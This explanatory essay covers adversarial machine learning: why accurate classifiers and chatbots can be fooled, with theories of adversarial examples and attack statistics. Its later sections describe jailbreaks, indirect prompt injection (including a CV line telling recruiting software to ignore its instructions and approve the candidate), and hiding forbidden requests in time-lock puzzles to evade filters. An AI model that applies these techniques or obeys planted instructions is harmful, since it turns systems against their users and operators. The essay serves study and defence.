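# Why accurate AI systems remain exploitable and hard to secure

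## Reliability on average and security against an attacker

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. A machine-learning system is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Its developers choose a general form, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit the data. Spam filters, image classifiers and chatbots are all built this way. Many of them are very accurate on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can still make them fail with inputs designed to do so. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, lists some well-known cases, including stop signs that vision systems misread as speed-limit signs.

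Researchers had found versions of the problem earlier in spam filters, but two papers from 2013 gave it its modern form. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) trained classifiers to tell malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting structural keywords in each file. An attacker can't easily remove keywords without corrupting the file, but can easily add them. When the classifiers were tuned to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files, malicious files almost always got past the simplest type of classifier after five to ten additions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, independently found the same weakness in image classifiers. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they could find a barely visible change that made the network give a wrong label. They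 called the altered images adversarial examples, which is now the standard term for inputs altered slightly and on purpose so that a model errs.

### Two kinds of error

These classifiers did well on ordinary tests, so the ordinary tests must have measured something other than resistance to attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the two quantities in a common notation. The ordinary one is the expected loss:

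$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as a photograph, and $y$ is the right answer for it. These pairs come from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which is roughly "the photographs the system will be given in use". The model's parameters are $\theta$, the loss $L$ is a penalty for a bad answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $R$ is the error rate. $R$ measures average-case performance, and it is easy to estimate by running the model on a few hundred or a few thousand cases drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ and taking the mean penalty.

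For adversarial robustness, an attacker gets to change each input before the model receives it:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The $\max$ selects the allowed change that is worst for the model. Everything outside the bracket stays the same, so the starting photograph is still an ordinary one and the attacker chooses only the change.

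A classifier's adversarial error can be much higher than its average-case error. Suppose a classifier gets 99 of 100 test images right, but for 60 of those 99, at least one allowed change, perhaps one in a million, flips the answer. Its average-case error is 1%, and random changes to the images would leave it at about 1%. Its adversarial error is 61%, counting the one image it already gets wrong and the 60 that an attacker could make it get wrong.

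The maximum is also much harder to measure than the average. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that computing it exactly is usually intractable, so researchers run the best attack they have and treat the damage as an estimate. If the estimate is wrong, it can only be too low, because a better attack may find a worse input. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under a given attack, therefore overstates the model's robustness when the attack is weak.

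### Many tries, and cleverer ones

It's tempting to think that a low enough failure rate amounts to security anyway. Suppose a chatbot with a rule against some kind of answer breaks the rule once in every thousand attempts, and suppose the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

with $p = 0.001$. For 100 attempts that comes to about 10%. For 1,000 it is 63%, and for 5,000 it is over 99%. An ordinary user who meets one bad answer in a thousand will probably shrug. An attacker needs only one, and a thousand attempts are a small job for a script.

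However, the formula overstates what repetition achieves, because real attempts are not independent. It can be checked against published figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will process. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) has later figures for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table's column for independent attempts applies the formula to each model's single-attempt rate. Comparisons between the Opus 4.5 rows and the others mean little, because the tests differ.

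| Model | One attempt | Attempts | If independent | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |

This is probably because some requests are much more likely to get through than others. In an extreme case, one request in a hundred gets through on a tenth of attempts and the other ninety-nine never do. The average success rate is still 0.1% per attempt, but a thousand attempts at every request will succeed on only one request in a hundred. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) analyzes mathematically how averaging over requests with different rates makes the share that get through grow slowly, often close to a power law in the number of attempts, although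 the paper disputes earlier claims that the fit is clean. This slow growth does little to protect a defender when the attacker can choose the target. In the extreme case, an attacker who finds the vulnerable request has a 65% chance of success within ten tries.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that a figure for $N$ attempts is meaningful only if the attempts really differ, which requires randomness in the attacker's wording, the model or its defence. In chatbots, the model or its defence normally has some randomness. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that a model that refuses a request may still give a harmful answer when the same request is repeated. The measured success rate depends heavily on how the answers are judged. Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success gave an apparent rate of 100%, while grading by a language model gave 50% and an informal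 reading by hand gave 42%.

The discussion so far assumes that an attacker tries inputs at random. An attacker who searches for failures is much more dangerous. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure, so the tester will almost surely conclude that the system never fails. An attacker who can tell which attempts come closer to causing a failure may find a bad input quickly.

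An attacker with a copy of an image classifier can search for small changes to an image that make the classifier fail. The calculation from pixels to label is long but mostly smooth, so the attacker can work out in which direction to nudge each pixel to make the right answer less likely, nudge them all a little, and repeat. Szegedy and colleagues compared the results of a similar search with random noise on images of handwritten digits. For one small network, changes found by the search with an average size of 0.058 (pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Even noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits left about half of the answers right, so testing with noise would not have revealed how fragile the network was.

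An attacker gets cruder feedback from a chatbot, usually only the reply, but even a refusal can help show what to rephrase. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes automated attacks that revise a request step by step, and reports that the successes came early. Under one method, 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, and the yield had dropped sharply by the third. Choosing a good reframing mattered more than making many revisions, so counting attempts can give a badly wrong estimate of how hard an attacker has to work.

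### Three attackers

Calling a system secure is meaningless without specifying the attacker. A threat model states what attackers want, what they know, what they may change and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence itself, partly because a security claim without one is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. The threat model also limits which attacks count against the defence. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, an attack that succeeds with a larger change may be well worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim.

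Researchers have studied the attacker who alters an image to fool a classifier for longer than any other. An attacker may want any wrong label or one particular error. A malware author, for example, only needs the malicious file to be classified as harmless. Researchers usually limit the image attacker by distance, so that no pixel's value may change by more than a small amount, conventionally written $\varepsilon$. The set $S$ in the second formula is then every change within that limit. Carlini and colleagues concede that the limit matches real threats poorly, since real attackers don't have to respect it, but they defend it as a well-defined minimum. A model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

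Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as help with weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. The user writes the whole message, so it doesn't have to stay close to an original, and $S$ includes nearly every message that fits in the input box. This attacker is limited mainly by the number of tries, the time they take, and the risk that the company closes the account. It is also unclear what should count as success, because a model may stop refusing and then produce something useless.

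The last of the three is an outsider who never talks to the model. Many language models now work as agents, which means that they carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a mailbox, and they take in emails, documents and code that strangers wrote. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe how an outsider can plant text in a web page or an email and wait for an agent to come across it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. This is called prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads to turn the model against its user or operator. The outsider may get no reply to learn from and may not know what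 task the agent is working on. But the user is now the victim, and often doesn't know that anything has happened.

OpenAI also uses the term "direct" prompt injection when users themselves try to override higher-priority instructions, and calls planted instructions "indirect" prompt injection. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker and on 3.77% of indirect ones. Both figures are shares of attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, not the probability that a customer will suffer a breach.

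Planted text works because the software around a language model joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and whatever the agent has fetched into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". Markers can show where the user's turn begins or where a fetched document ends, but the markers are tokens too. Training can make a model much more likely to obey the developer than the document. This is a learned tendency with a failure rate, and nothing in the model's design enforces it.

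Opinions differ on how permanent this is. Schneier on Security says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. David C is more careful and calls it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully fix it. The more careful view seems right, because today's models take in instructions and data as a single stream, and a design that really kept them apart would change the argument.

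### Attacks fitted to the defence

Once developers add a defence, the attacker's knowledge of it matters. A static attack comes from a fixed set and is not adjusted to the defence, while an adaptive attack is designed or revised for that particular defence. Carlini and colleagues regard tests with non-adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility", because existing attacks were developed against existing defences and may fail against a new one for reasons that have little to do with how secure it is.

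The PDF experiments contain an early example. Neural networks at first looked far more robust than the other classifiers. Their score was nearly flat for most malicious files, so the search had no slope to follow and stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that made each file more like typical harmless files. This allowed the search to continue, and many more files evaded detection. The networks had been just as vulnerable before, but the first attack was poorly suited to them. Later defences made image classifiers look robust in the same misleading way, sometimes by accident, and researchers call this effect gradient masking.

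Building an adaptive attack is slow work that has to be done separately for each defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes the process for thirteen published defences. For each one, the researchers read the paper for reasons the defence might still fail, studied the source code, wrote down their hypotheses and built an attack around the most promising ones.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883, a cryptographic system must remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and only a small secret, the key, may stay hidden. Defenders of AI systems sometimes object that a real attacker would know less than the one described here, but Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning as well. They add two conditions for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and an attacker must not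 be able to extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

A white-box test gives the attacker full knowledge of the model, while a black-box test gives little or nothing beyond the ability to send inputs and see outputs. A model that withstands every white-box attack will also withstand the black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold. Secrecy also offers limited protection. Biggio and colleagues repeated their experiment with an attacker who had no access to the classifier's parameters or training data, only 100 sample files and the classifier's verdicts on them. That attacker trained a substitute classifier, worked out how to evade it, and got past the real one almost as often as an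 attacker with full knowledge.

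## Theories of why accurate models can be fooled

The attacker who got past Biggio and colleagues' PDF classifier had practised only on a substitute classifier. Image classifiers have the same weakness. A change computed against one network often fools another with a different design or different training pictures. Researchers call this transfer, and it suggests that the errors come from something the networks share, not from random flaws in each one. An explanation also has to account for the digit experiments, in which tiny designed changes ruined a network's accuracy while heavier random noise did no harm. No theory is generally accepted, and several may be true at once.

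### Small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks can be fooled because they behave too much like linear classifiers when the input changes only slightly. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results, and picks a class according to whether the total, called the score, is positive or negative. Earlier speculation had blamed the irregularity of such complicated networks.

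A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, which here run from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and the attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, which is hard to see. One such change moves the score by about 0.0006. But the attacker can raise every number with a positive weight and lower every number with a negative one, so that all the effects point the same way:

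$$3072 \times 0.02 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 1.93$$

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of the effects cancel. A sum of $n$ random steps is typically about as large as $\sqrt{n}$ steps in one direction, so the score moves by only about

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.02 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.035$$

The designed change is about 55 times as powerful as the random one, although it changes no pixel by more. If the score starts at 1 and the usual logistic formula converts scores to probabilities, the designed change cuts the classifier's confidence from 73% to 28%, while the random one moves it by less than a percentage point. The attacker's advantage is $\sqrt{n}$, so it grows with the size of the image. It is nearly 390 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size.

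Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to build an attack called the fast gradient sign method, which does the gradual search described earlier in a single step and changes every pixel by the same amount. They tested it on handwritten digits with changes of 0.25, which are visible but leave the digits readable. A linear classifier's error rate at telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training that network on images with random noise barely helped, which fits the theory, because random noise almost never lines up with the weights.

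The strongest evidence against the linear theory in its literal form comes from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). Many networks compute a function made of linear pieces joined together, and the paper's method traces exactly which pieces lie between an image and its altered version. The theory predicts that both images lie on the same piece, but they lay on different pieces, with more joins in the attack direction than in a random one. This does not invalidate the theory's arithmetic, because small effects still add up if the slope changes from piece to piece but keeps roughly the same direction. The success of single-step attacks suggests that the slope often does.

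A more recent experiment also suggests that weighted sums make models easier to fool. The last layer of an image classifier normally computes one such sum per class. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced it with a layer that measures the distance to the centre of each class. The new version stayed accurate under small attacks that made the usual version's accuracy collapse, but it was worse at telling similar classes apart. The comparison used one gradient-based attack, so gradient masking may account for part of the difference.

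The linear theory does not explain why networks learn weights that make them rely on differences small enough for an attacker to reverse. If the scores of the two classes were 50 units apart, a shift of 1.93 would not change the prediction.

### Patterns that predict well and break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the problem to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as how furry a picture looks, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

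$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the attacker has made the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps a network predict the correct label, but small changes to the input can make it misleading. An example might be a faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs, and that an attacker can add or erase without anyone noticing. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not, so the network will use the texture along with the ears and the tail. Two networks trained on similar pictures will tend to learn the same textures, which would explain why attacks designed for one network often transfer to another.

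To test this idea, the researchers took each training image, picked a wrong class for it, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with the wrong class, so a person would see a dog labelled "cat" or a ship labelled "frog". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful.

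| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, wrong class fixed for each true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the strongest evidence, because every dog in that version carried the same wrong label. A network that learned from visible shapes would have given normal dogs that label and failed badly, so the 43.7% must come from the faint patterns that the alterations introduced. The random version is slightly weaker evidence, because a small amount of its accuracy can come from visible features that leak into the alterations.

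The researchers also rebuilt the training images so that they contained mainly the features used by a robust network, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network was fairly robust, even though its training included no attacks. Robustness can therefore depend on the training data as well as on how the network learns.

The experiment shows that fragile but predictive patterns exist and that networks use them but, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, not that every adversarial example exploits them. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights.

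Researchers also disagree about how strange and how useful the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people can see, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes their usefulness, arguing that if they were as good as ordinary features, they should be enough to learn good general representations of images. Neither objection overturns the relabelling result, since a pattern only has to raise accuracy on the training task for a network to learn it.

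### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

If some of a network's accuracy comes from fragile patterns, the network might become less accurate when it stops using them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides a classifier's error under attack into natural error, which occurs without an attacker, and boundary error, which occurs only when an attacker pushes inputs across the boundary between classes. In the earlier example, the classifier's 61% adversarial error consisted of one percentage point of natural error and 60 points of boundary error. Accuracy and robustness conflict when boundary error can't be reduced without raising natural error.

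*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that an accurate classifier can be easy to fool. In its invented task, each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) in 95% of cases, and many weak features, say 10,000. Each weak feature has an average of 0.03 in the direction of the label and random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it is nearly useless alone. Averaging all the weak features reduces the noise to 0.01 and leaves the signal at 0.03, so a classifier that uses the average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 hardly changes the strong feature but can turn the average from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes that classifier wrong more than 99% of the time.

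The theorem shows that any classifier for this task with ordinary error $\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong, and no classifier can get both right. The strong feature is right on 95% of ordinary inputs and wrong on 5%, a ratio of 19 to 1, so each point of ordinary accuracy gained on the rarer inputs can reduce robust accuracy by 19 points. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself.

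Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image collections are not like this. They measured the distance between each training image and the closest image of a different class, defining distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value.

| Images | Usual limit on the attacker | Closest pair from different classes |
|---|---|---|
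| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every row, the gap is more than twice the attacker's limit, and Yang and colleagues prove that this is enough for a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier to exist. Their classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of each class and chooses the closest class. If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a change smaller than $r$ cannot make an image closer to another class than to its own. The proof does not apply to the task in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, because the classes in that task overlap.

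The reply is convincing about these datasets, but its proof requires a classifier with access to every possible picture of a dog, and a real one has only its training examples. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained to resist attacks had trouble extending that resistance to new images. One of them withstood attacks on about 93% of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 43.5% of the test images. They conclude that the loss of accuracy seen in robust training comes from current methods and is not inherent.

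Standard training can produce a fragile classifier even when accuracy and robustness need not conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training finds an accurate, fragile one because its loss does not favour robustness.

### Geometry in many dimensions

Another family of theories attributes adversarial examples to the number of input dimensions, which for an image is the number of pixel values. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task with no faint textures. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network classifies which sphere the point is on. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million random test points.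 A search still found errors on the inner sphere, on average 0.18 away from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors also lay on the sphere itself, so they were the same kind of input the network had been trained on.

Part of the reason is a peculiarity of high-dimensional spheres: nearly all of the surface lies close to any given equator. Suppose a classifier's errors all sit together around one pole and make up 1% of the surface. In three dimensions that is a small cap far from most points. In 500 dimensions the cap has to reach almost to the equator to cover 1%, so nearly every point is close to it. Gilmer and colleagues prove that no arrangement of the errors does better than this. In $n$ dimensions, if a share $\mu$ of the surface is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

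$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share $\mu$ in the upper tail of a normal distribution. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the distance is about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in 10 million only raises it to about 0.23. On this task, then, a developer who wants modest robustness needs extraordinary accuracy.

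A classifier with no errors at all escapes the bound, and the researchers obtained one by giving a simpler, well-suited network unlimited training data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, went further and proved a result that also covers perfect classifiers. They consider images as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. In the form in which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate the theorem, a random image from that class is either misclassified or within distance $\varepsilon$ of a different label, with a probability of at least

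$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

$U$ is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. If the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, $U$ is 1, and a distance of 1 gives a probability above 99%. For a 32-by-32 colour image, that distance amounts to changing each pixel value by about 0.018.

The guarantee depends heavily on $U$, and real photographs are far from evenly spread, since almost every point in the cube looks like television static. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a region half as wide as the cube in each of the 3,072 directions. Then $U$ is $2^{3072}$, and the formula gives no guarantee until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 26, which is almost half the diagonal of the cube and not a small change. Shafahi and colleagues argue that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. They also note that their guarantee is weak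 when the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately, as it does in much of the research.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption. They used the same images at several resolutions, which changed the number of dimensions but not the content. As resolution rose, the share of the space occupied by each class shrank exponentially, which is the opposite of what the inevitability theorems require. Yet attacks became easier in every kind of network they tried. Forcing a particular wrong label required changing the image only slightly more than forcing any wrong label, and this difference also shrank as resolution rose.

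So dimension matters, but probably not for the reason the theorems give. The linear theory is at least consistent with the trend, because in that theory the advantage of a designed change over a random one grows with the number of inputs, however the images are spread. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the networks' design or geometry combined with the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, also concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably does not explain practical attacks by itself.

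### More data, more parameters, more computation

Even where a robust classifier exists, learning it may take more examples than learning an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple task in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Each class is a cloud of points around its own centre in $d$ dimensions. Each coordinate carries a signal of about 1 and noise of up to about $d^{1/4}$, or roughly 7 for 3,072 dimensions. A single training example, used as the weights, is enough for an accurate classifier. Those weights are mostly noise, but the noise cancels when the classifier adds up thousands of coordinates.

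As in the linear example, an attacker can exploit each of those noisy weights, so the noise doesn't cancel out. The developer has to average enough examples to reduce the noise in each weight to about the size of the signal, which takes roughly $\sqrt{d}$ examples, or about 55 in this case, ignoring constants. The theorem applies to every learning method, however much computing power it uses.

The size of the gap depends on the data. For a second task with nearly black-and-white inputs, the same researchers found that a simple rounding step removes it. Carmon and colleagues later showed that the extra examples don't need labels, which makes them much easier to collect. The result is still consistent with what happens with real images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data, and concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust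 classifiers that generalize. Yang and colleagues measured a large difference between training and test images, which is consistent with that conclusion.

Robustness may also require larger networks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions so closely that it also fits random errors in their labels. They prove that somewhere its output must change at a rate of at least about

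$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

per unit of change in the input. A steep output is bad for robustness, because a small push can then change the answer. To keep the slope near 1, the model needs about $nd$ parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, which gives roughly 150 million. A model with a hundredth as many would have to be about ten times as steep. About $n$ parameters would be enough just to fit the examples, so smoothness costs a factor of $d$.

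The law sets a minimum but does not guarantee that a large network will be smooth. It also assumes noisy labels, a model that fits the noise, and inputs drawn from a mixture of distributions that each spread out as a high-dimensional sphere does. Evidence that real images cluster tightly weakens the last assumption, although replacing $d$ with a smaller "effective" number of dimensions may preserve part of the argument. The law does not apply to a model that stops training before it fits the noise.

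Models can also be fooled because finding a robust one takes too much computation. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task on which a simple method quickly learns an accurate classifier, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to learn a robust one. But no efficient method that learns only from averages over the data, as many standard techniques do, can find the robust classifier. It is not known whether recognizing photographs resembles this task.

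### Features that share space

The theories so far treat the network largely as a black box. The superposition account looks inside. A network represents an input internally as a list of numbers, and researchers often think of a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. Superposition means that a network represents more features than the space has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

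$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

Interference is the total amount that other active features add to the reading of a target feature because they overlap with it. It stays small on ordinary inputs, which activate few features at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once. If a thousand features each overlap with the target by 0.05, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.02, the reading of the target rises by 1. The linear theory applies the same arithmetic to pixels instead of internal features. Interference would also explain why the attacker's changes look like noise to people, since they slightly raise many unrelated features.

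*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported a link between vulnerability to attacks and superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal numbers to hold them. It studied very small networks and left open how much the link matters in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested whether each affects the other, using small networks trained to represent 100 features with 20 internal numbers. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable, while training the networks on attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness reduces superposition, and only indirectly. A tool that separates overlapping features worked better on robust versions of the network, which suggests less overlap.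 Strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features as normal images in the network's last stage.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made sharper predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In small artificial networks, they used the feature directions to calculate what the best attack should look like, and the attacks that a search found closely matched the prediction. When a network had enough dimensions for every class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The theory also predicted when attacks on one network would work on another. Only 5% transferred when the training data left networks free to arrange their features differently, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on all of them.

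The evidence that superposition makes networks vulnerable is weaker in larger image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues forced networks to represent CIFAR-10's ten classes in two dimensions, and the predicted interference between classes matched the structure of successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, attacks still succeeded, but the correlation dropped to 0.16, so interference explained little about them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that it is the main cause, but testing this would require changing the amount of superposition in a large network while leaving everything else alone, which no one can yet do.

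### Language models and their filters

Theories about small changes to an image do not directly apply to chatbots, because users can type almost anything. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) instead treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, which makes up a small share $\alpha$. Training the model to behave well reduces $\alpha$, but not to zero.

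As the model processes a prompt, the balance shifts toward whichever component was more likely to produce such text. If each sentence of an attacker's prompt multiplies the odds of the bad component by $e^{\beta}$ on average, the two components are about equally likely after

$$k \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

sentences. With $\beta = 1$ and a bad share of one in a million, that is 14 sentences. If further training reduces the share to one in a trillion, it is 28. Making bad behaviour a million times rarer only doubles the length of the prompt.

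The easiest assumption to dispute in this result is that the components stay distinguishable however long the text gets. A real model may have no separate bad component that a prompt can bring forward. The theorem also proves that a suitable prompt exists without giving an efficient way to find it. A strict limit on prompt length would avoid the guarantee, but many uses of chatbots need long inputs. Training that removed a behaviour completely would also avoid it, but nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm that a behaviour is gone.

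Developers often check requests before they reach the model, using a filter that is smaller and needs less computing power. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on such filters using time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic messages that are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to open, even with many computers. An attacker could hide a forbidden request in such a puzzle and disguise the puzzle as an innocent prompt. A model with enough computing time can recover the request and answer it, but a filter with less time cannot distinguish the disguised prompt from a harmless one. The paper also describes a setting in which filtering the model's answers is computationally infeasible.

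The theorem shows that there are models that no such filter can protect. It does not show that today's chatbots would unpack and obey a puzzle of this kind, and it does not cover filters with as much computing time as the model. The paper concludes more broadly that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. That goes beyond the proof if it is meant to apply to real products, where a filter that stops most attackers may be well worth having.

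Only a few of these results depend on a problem being hard for computers. The theorems on spheres and cubes, on the conflict between accuracy and robustness, on data and parameters, and on mixtures of behaviour hold regardless of computing power. The result of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only one type of learning method. The result of Ball and colleagues assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

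None of them relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted that conjecture in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The best-known time-lock puzzle assumes that large numbers are hard to factor and that a long chain of multiplications has no shortcut. Faster-than-exponential factoring algorithms have existed for decades, so the puzzle's security never depended on the hypothesis. A practical algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check would break the puzzle and invalidate the proof that relies on it.

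### From theorems to real systems

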